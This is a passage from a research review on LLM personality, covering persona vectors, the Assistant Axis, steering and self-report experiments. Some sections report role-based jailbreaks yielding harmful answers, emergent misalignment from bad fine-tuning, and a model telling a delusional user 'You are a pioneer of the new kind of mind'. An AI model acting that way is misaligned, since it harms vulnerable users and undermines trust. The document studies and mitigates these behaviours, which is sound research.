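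If self-descriptions are mostly about assistants in general, an inventory could correctly show that assistants are kinder than base models even if it couldn't tell two assistants apart. The correlations between post-trained models don't test this possibility. Song and colleagues' results from four pairs of base and post-trained models count against it, because kindness rose almost every time on the questionnaires but only slightly more often than it fell in the replies. That evidence is limited, however, to four pairs and one set of prewritten replies. In a stronger test, people would rate free replies from many base models and their post-trained versions without knowing which was which.

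Poor self-knowledge may also be hard to fix. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models, each on records of its own behavior, and the models got better at predicting that kind of behavior. But the fine-tuning also changed how they behaved, so their new self-descriptions partly described their old behavior.

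## What activations show about the assistant character

Retraining a model to describe itself better can change the behavior it is supposed to describe. Researchers can avoid this by reading the model's activations, the lists of thousands of numbers that each layer of the model uses to represent each piece of text. If post-training gave the model a character, the character should be detectable in these numbers, and changing them should change what the model does.

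### From two sets of replies to one direction

Much of this work builds on persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025 for traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* sets out the method, which for kindness would go like this:

1. Write two opposite instructions, one to be kind and one to be unkind.
2. Have the model answer the same questions under each instruction.
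3. Have a judge model score every reply from 0 to 100 for the trait, and drop incoherent replies and those that don't follow their instruction.
4. At one layer, average the activations over the text of each reply, and then over all the replies in each set.
5. Subtract one average from the other.

*v* = (average activations of the kind replies) − (average activations of the unkind replies)

The third step filters the replies because a model may ignore the instruction. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), which built a vector for altruism, kept a pair of replies only if the altruistic one scored at least 50 and the other scored less.

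Suppose a layer had only two numbers, and the kind replies averaged (4, 1) and the unkind ones (1, 5). Then *v*, the difference between them, is (3, −4), and dividing by its length of 5 gives (0.6, −0.8). A researcher can score the kindness of a new reply with activations (3, 2) by multiplying each activation by the matching number in (0.6, −0.8) and adding the results, which gives 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 × 2 = 0.2. The kind average scores 1.6 and the unkind one −3.4, so the new reply is nearer the kind end.

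That measurement, called a projection, can't show that the direction causes anything. Kind replies might also be longer, and *v* might mostly track length. Steering tests for a cause by adding some of the direction while the model writes:

new activations = old activations + *s* × (*v* / length of *v*)

With a strength *s* of 2, the activations (3, 2) become (4.2, 0.4), and the projection rises from 0.2 to 2.2. If the replies become kinder, and steering along random directions at the same strength doesn't have this effect, something in *v* can cause kindness. The model may still not use that direction without steering, so researchers can remove the direction and see whether the behavior goes away.

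*Tracing Persona Vectors* applied the method to a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model at many points in its pretraining. Base models don't follow system prompts, so the researchers described a character in the third person ("Alex operates with intent to cause harm") and asked what Alex would do. Usable vectors for evil and sycophancy appeared within the first 0.22 percent of pretraining, long before anyone trained the model to be an assistant.

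### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped the characters that Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B can play to see where the assistant stands among them, which a vector for one trait doesn't show. They listed 275 roles, such as editor, gamer, ghost and hive, and wrote five system prompts for each. Combining these prompts with 240 questions gave 1,200 replies per role. A judge model checked how fully each reply was in character, and the researchers averaged the activations of the replies that passed.

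They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the roles differ most. Between 4 and 19 components were enough to explain 70 percent of the differences between roles. The main component was nearly the same in all three models, with fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts at one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other.

Lu and colleagues also recorded each model answering the questions as itself. On a scale where the two most extreme roles mark 0 and 1, this default assistant was only 0.03 from one end of the main component, but at least 0.27 from either end of each of the next nine. They computed the components from the roles alone, so the method did not guarantee that the assistant would fall near an end. The list of roles probably matters, though. If all 275 had been office jobs, rather than including roles such as ghost, the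 largest difference between them might have been something else.

The Assistant Axis itself is a difference of averages, like a persona vector:

Assistant Axis = (average activations of the default assistant) − (average activations of the fully played roles)

The researchers repeated the mapping with 240 traits instead of roles. The main component had conscientious, methodical and calm at one end, and flippant, mercurial and bitter at the other. This contrast resembles the change in questionnaire scores after post-training, although the mapping used no questionnaires.

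Character is only part of what activations represent. Across 18,777 replies from ordinary chats, the persona components explained 19 to 34 percent of the variation in activations. Lu and colleagues think the rest probably reflects the content and grammar of the replies. Content may also account for some of the variation that the persona components explain, since a model playing a pirate is likely to talk about ships.

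When Qwen was told to be an economist and asked where it came from, it answered that Alibaba had developed it. When its activations were steered away from the Assistant, it answered that it was born in São Paulo. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

The axis affects how the model behaves as well as how it describes itself. Jailbreaks that assign the model a harmful role produced harmful responses 65 to 89 percent of the time, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 percent for the same kinds of questions without a jailbreak. Steering toward the Assistant significantly reduced harmful responses, and the model usually still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer.

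**The axis in base models.** Lu and colleagues also repeated the mapping with Gemma's base model and found nearly identical components. But they had the base model read replies that the post-trained model had written, so the result shows only that a base model represents the differences between characters in a text. It might not produce the same range of characters by itself.

In their other, more informative test of base models, they added the axis from post-trained models to the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, then had them complete sentences such as "I would describe myself as". Both models mentioned agreeable traits, such as friendly and kind, more often. Gemma also mentioned extraverted and neurotic traits less often, and Llama mentioned traits related to openness less often.

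These changes partly match the effects of post-training on inventories, though the drops in openness and extraversion fit the results from the scenario benchmark TRAIT better than those from the BFI. So a single direction taken from ordinary replies can produce several of the changes at once. But the experiment doesn't show that post-training raised the scores by moving the model along this direction. To test that, researchers would have to measure where the base and post-trained models fall along it while they answer the same inventory.

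### Drifting away from the assistant

A stable character should also last through a conversation. Lu and colleagues had other AI models play users in four kinds of conversation, with 100 conversations of each kind and up to 15 turns in each. The tested models stayed close to the Assistant end during coding and writing help, but drifted far from it when users worked through emotional problems or discussed the nature of AI.

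The latest user message predicted 53 to 77 percent of the variation in the model's position on the axis. The model stayed near the Assistant when users asked for checklists or technical explanations, and moved away when they demanded that it reflect on its own workings or say what an experience was like.

Drift made harmful behavior more likely but didn't guarantee it. In a separate test, the researchers gave the model a role in the first turn and a harmful request in the second. The further the first reply was from the Assistant end, the more often the model complied, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, but the model was more harmful when playing the demon.

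To prevent drift, the researchers set a minimum position on the axis. When the activations fell below this minimum, the researchers added just enough of the axis to bring them back to it. In Qwen and Llama, this cut harmful responses to role-based jailbreaks by nearly 60 percent without lowering overall performance on four ability tests. In one conversation, Qwen had told a user with delusions, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind". With the minimum in place, Qwen encouraged healthier behavior.

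Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training moves a model to one region of persona space but "only loosely tethers" it there. This is a weaker version of the character reading, in which the model has a default character that some conversations can dislodge. The loose tether also makes it hard to guess which character answers an inventory. Rating an item from 1 to 5 is a small, well-defined task, which should keep the model near the Assistant, but it also requires the model to reflect on itself, which should push it away.

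### What the assistant's character consists of

The Assistant Axis combines everything that distinguishes the default assistant from the average role, including tone, helpfulness and claims to be an AI. Some of these can be separated with a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. For a polite reply about soup, a politeness feature might have a strength of 3 and a cooking feature a strength of 2, with nearly all the others at zero. Researchers read the passages where a feature is most active to decide what to call it, and they can use it to steer the model as with any other direction.

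Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used this method to find out what changes inside GPT-4o when narrow training on bad advice or insecure code makes it misbehave broadly. They ranked 2.1 million features by how much their activity rose after the training, steered the model with the top 1,000, and kept the ten that controlled misbehavior most strongly.

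The strongest of the ten features was a "toxic persona" feature, which was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters and on jailbreaks that assign a role. Steering toward it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and steering away from it suppressed misbehavior in the retrained models. Its activity rose even when only 5 percent of the training examples were bad, a level at which the misbehavior test detected nothing. Several of the other nine features concerned sarcasm or satire, so the model may have learned partly from parodies of bad advice.

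Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found a similar pattern in four open models. Harmful fine-tuning strengthened features for jailbreak personas, deception and manipulation, and weakened features for the assistant's identity. Steering with a single feature made up to 62 percent of a well-behaved model's answers misaligned. The researchers searched a million web documents for the sources of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

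These experiments support the idea that training can change behavior by strengthening one character and weakening another. But like the behavioral experiments on emergent misalignment, they start from models already trained as assistants.

In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked whether the assistant's features disappear when the model plays someone else. They gave Gemma 3 4B emotional messages and had it reply as itself, a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot or a dog called Poppy. They also had it write stories about characters with strong emotions. They filtered out features that were rare, equally common across conditions or tied to the prompt's wording, then steered the model with each remaining feature to see what it did.

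Fifteen of the remaining features made other speakers more like the assistant. One made them validate the user's feelings, and it was active in at least 99.5 percent of replies from the assistant and from all four roles. Another, which made speakers describe themselves as artificial, was active in 47 to 99 percent of replies, depending on the role. In stories, the features for the assistant's traits and identity were almost always inactive, except for one in an early layer. Danilov and colleagues conclude that a role is added to the assistant rather than replacing it. They also found support for this in Llama 3.1 8B.

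The validation feature may represent comforting a user, whoever does the comforting, which would be a simpler explanation for part of the contrast. A model playing a janitor still has an upset user to answer, while a story has no user to comfort. This explanation fits the feature for an artificial identity less well, because a janitor has no obvious reason to be artificial. Testing a story in which one character consoles another by chat would help separate the two explanations.

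The result also complicates the pirate test proposed earlier for Claude Haiku's habit of answering "No" to simple arithmetic. If a model playing a role keeps much of the assistant character, Haiku may answer "No" as a pirate because the habit carried over from the assistant.

Danilov and colleagues found two more features that seem to switch the model from detached assistance to immersed storytelling. One was active in nearly all replies from three of the four roles but in only 4.3 percent of ordinary assistant replies. That share rose to 23 percent when users expressed stress. In these cases the assistant sometimes became theatrical, which resembles the drift in emotional conversations.

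### One assistant in 31 languages

Lu and colleagues worked in English. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, extracted the Assistant Axis separately in 31 languages, using Qwen 3 32B and a smaller set of roles and questions. They compared the axes by cosine similarity.

| Comparison with the English axis | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
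| A second extraction in English | 0.969 |
| Spanish, the most similar | 0.911 |
| Average of 30 languages | 0.743 |
| Swahili, the least similar | 0.378 |

Two separate extractions of the Swahili axis had a similarity of 0.886 to each other, so noise explains little of the difference between the Swahili and English axes. In general, languages with less web text had axes less similar to the English one, and their default assistant was closer to the role-playing end. Chinese was an exception because it has plenty of web text, but its axis had a similarity of only 0.62 to the English one.

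The differences had only a small effect on behavior. When Yoo and colleagues steered the model away from the Assistant during a jailbreak, using a language's own axis led to harmful help 2.1 percentage points more often than using the English axis. Directions that differ a lot can therefore have similar effects. Part of the difference may also reflect how well the model handles each language. It fully played its role in 82 percent of replies in the languages with the most web text, but in only 38 percent in those with the least. Nobody checked the machine translations of the prompts, either. Even so, the results give a reason to test inventories in several languages before treating an English profile as the model's character.

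### A number instead of a sentence

All these directions come from replies in full sentences, while an inventory answer is usually a single digit. A direction that makes a model kinder in conversation may have no effect on whether the model answers 4 or 5 to an inventory item.

Suppose post-training raises a model's agreeableness score. Researchers could remove different directions from the post-trained model and see which of them brings the score back down:

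| Direction removed | Result | Reading it would favor |
|---|---|---|
| The Assistant Axis, taken from conversations | Score falls, and replies to users become less considerate | Character |
| The difference between prompts that announce a personality test and prompts that announce a spelling test | Score falls, but replies to users stay the same | Self-presentation |
| A habit of using rating scales, taken from ratings of neutral things such as word length | Score falls on rating scales, but not on scenario items or in replies | Format |

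None of the work described here runs this full comparison, but several experiments cover parts of it.

Researchers can steer inventory scores. In *PERSONA* (2026), adding more of a trait vector raised the matching BFI score roughly linearly. The exception was the vector for "dependable", which stopped having an effect, perhaps because the model's self-rating was already so high.

Results for longer text are mixed. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, had Llama 3.3 70B complete a personality inventory as 406 fictional characters and used the scores to find a direction for each trait. When the model had to choose five of ten statements to describe itself, steering reliably changed how many extraverted statements it chose. Steering had little effect on open-ended writing, and extra context in the prompt could override it.

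Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026), in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, steered open-ended answers much more successfully, and their comparison suggests why some directions fail. They worked with 14 post-trained models and statements such as "I like to see the best in others". For one kind of vector, the model answered "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a statement described it. For another, it gave the statement itself in reply to "Tell me about yourself". The table shows how often each kind had the strongest effect among six methods, counting ties:

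| Source of the vector | Inventory | Open-ended scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" or "No" answers | 28.6% | 1.2% |
| Full statements | 47.3% | 89.5% |

Blas and colleagues point out that activations from the one-word answers strongly encode "yes" and "no". A direction taken from these activations may therefore change how a model fills in a form without changing much else, as the format reading predicts. The size of the gap is less certain because the program that scored the scenarios was trained on the same full statements, which gave the full-statement vectors an advantage.

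### Steering what a model says and what it does

Even in the open-ended scenarios, models only described what they would do. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) compared how the same steering affected questionnaire answers and decisions. They gave four post-trained models two questionnaires, the BFI and one about risky activities. They also had the models play two games, deciding how many cards to turn over in one and how far to pump up a balloon in the other. They built the steering directions from four kinds of material.

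The table gives the median effect of each kind, as a multiple of the typical variation among random directions. The researchers counted anything above 3.5 as a real effect.

| Material used to build the direction | Effect on decisions | Effect on questionnaires |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to take or avoid risks in the game | 6.2 | 6.9 on the BFI, 33.4 on the risk questionnaire |
| The model's own choices in the game | 42.1 | 1.8 |
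| Descriptions of people who like risk | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Big Five profiles typical of such people | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Personality descriptions changed the models' questionnaire answers but not their decisions in the games, even with stronger steering. Across five methods, four models and two games, none of the 40 tests showed a real effect on decisions, compared with 31 of 40 on questionnaires.

Only the game instructions changed both reported and actual risk-taking, and that effect seems to depend largely on wording such as "as many cards as possible". After Kocielnik and colleagues removed activation directions for cues such as large quantities, the instructions kept 32 percent of their effect on decisions. When the researchers combined a direction for decisions with an opposing one for self-report, reported and actual risk-taking moved in opposite directions in 69 to 89 percent of attempts, depending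 on the model.

This result is the clearest evidence from activations that inventory answers don't measure conduct. If one persona produced both the answers and the conduct, a direction that made the model call itself a thrill-seeker should also have made it turn over more cards, but it didn't. The result fits the self-presentation and format readings, but it also fits a character with poor self-knowledge.

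However, risk-taking is a hard case for the character reading. Directions built from a model's choices in one game kept only 7 percent of their effect in the other, so the models may have had no general tendency to take risks that a questionnaire could measure. People's risk-taking also varies from one area of life to another. Kindness might be different, particularly since steering along the Assistant Axis changes how often models help with harmful requests. Repeating the experiment with agreeableness and free conversation would be more relevant to the changes post-training causes.

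Asking a model to rate itself can change its activations. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) built activation directions for happiness, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight post-trained models. At each turn of 800 conversations, they read the activations during the model's reply, then asked it to rate itself from 0 to 9, for example on how happy it was "right now".

The question moved the activations a median of 3.1 standard deviations along these directions, compared with an ordinary next message. A question about the length of the previous reply moved them just as far, so mentioning feelings didn't cause the shift. The ratings were much more closely related to the activations after the question than to those before it. Even where there was a clear link, the activations before the question explained an average of only 2 percent of the variation in ratings, compared with 13.6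 percent for those after it.

Ratings also weren't specific. A rating was most strongly linked to the direction for the feeling being rated in only 9 of the 32 combinations of model and feeling. A model's rating of its own happiness correlated with its rating of the user's happiness nearly as closely as with its rating of the happiness of "the assistant".

A passing mood isn't a trait, and a stable trait might persist despite the disturbance. The activations after the question may already encode the number the model is about to give, which would inflate the link between activations and answers. But a position on the Assistant Axis measured in conversation evidently can't replace one measured while the model fills in an inventory.

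### Activations before and after post-training

Finding out what post-training adds requires comparing a base model with its post-trained version. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) did this in Llama 3.1 8B for a habit that affects conduct, agreeing with an answer asserted in the prompt. It examined attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one place in the text to another. The heads behind the habit already existed in the base model, but after post-training, the ten strongest in the early layers had more than twice the effect (0.116 compared with 0.051).

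In *Tracing Persona Vectors*, steering toward rudeness became less effective after supervised fine-tuning, but steering toward evil or sycophancy did so only after preference training. When Lee and colleagues tested Tulu 2, nearly all the change in questionnaire scores occurred during supervised fine-tuning. The models and measures differ, but if both results held in one model, its self-description would mostly change before its resistance to steering toward evil or sycophancy did.

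*Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (Hsu, Chou and Chen, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of base and post-trained models during questionnaires. It used 272 Taiwanese students' answers to seven questionnaires on subjects such as empathy, loneliness and the Big Five. A model saw one student's answers to one questionnaire and had to answer the others as that student. The study tested seven base models and their post-trained versions, all without a chat template.

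They also built a direction for each of the 16 traits and feelings in the questionnaires, and checked whether those with correlated scores among the students had similar directions. In the table, a match of 1 would be perfect. The last column compares how strongly traits are linked in the model's answers and in the students' answers, where 1 means equally strongly.

| Model | Match between directions and students' scores | Strength of links in the answers |
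|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base | −0.06 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3 8B, post-trained | 0.37 | 1.35 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, base | 0.13 | 1.28 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, post-trained | 0.66 | 1.53 |

In these larger models, post-training was associated with a more human-like internal arrangement of traits and with exaggerated links between traits in their answers. Much of the information was already in the base models' activations, from which a simple statistical model could predict the students' answers and recover links about as strong as those from the post-trained versions. The base models may also have scored low on the match because they are worse at following the prompts used to build the directions.

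These answers were supposed to describe students, so the assistant's own character can't easily explain why the links between traits became stronger. The same may be true of Han and colleagues' finding that Big Five and self-regulation scores fit together better after post-training. Post-training may have taught the models a more orderly pattern of how traits go together in people, which they apply to anyone they describe, including themselves.
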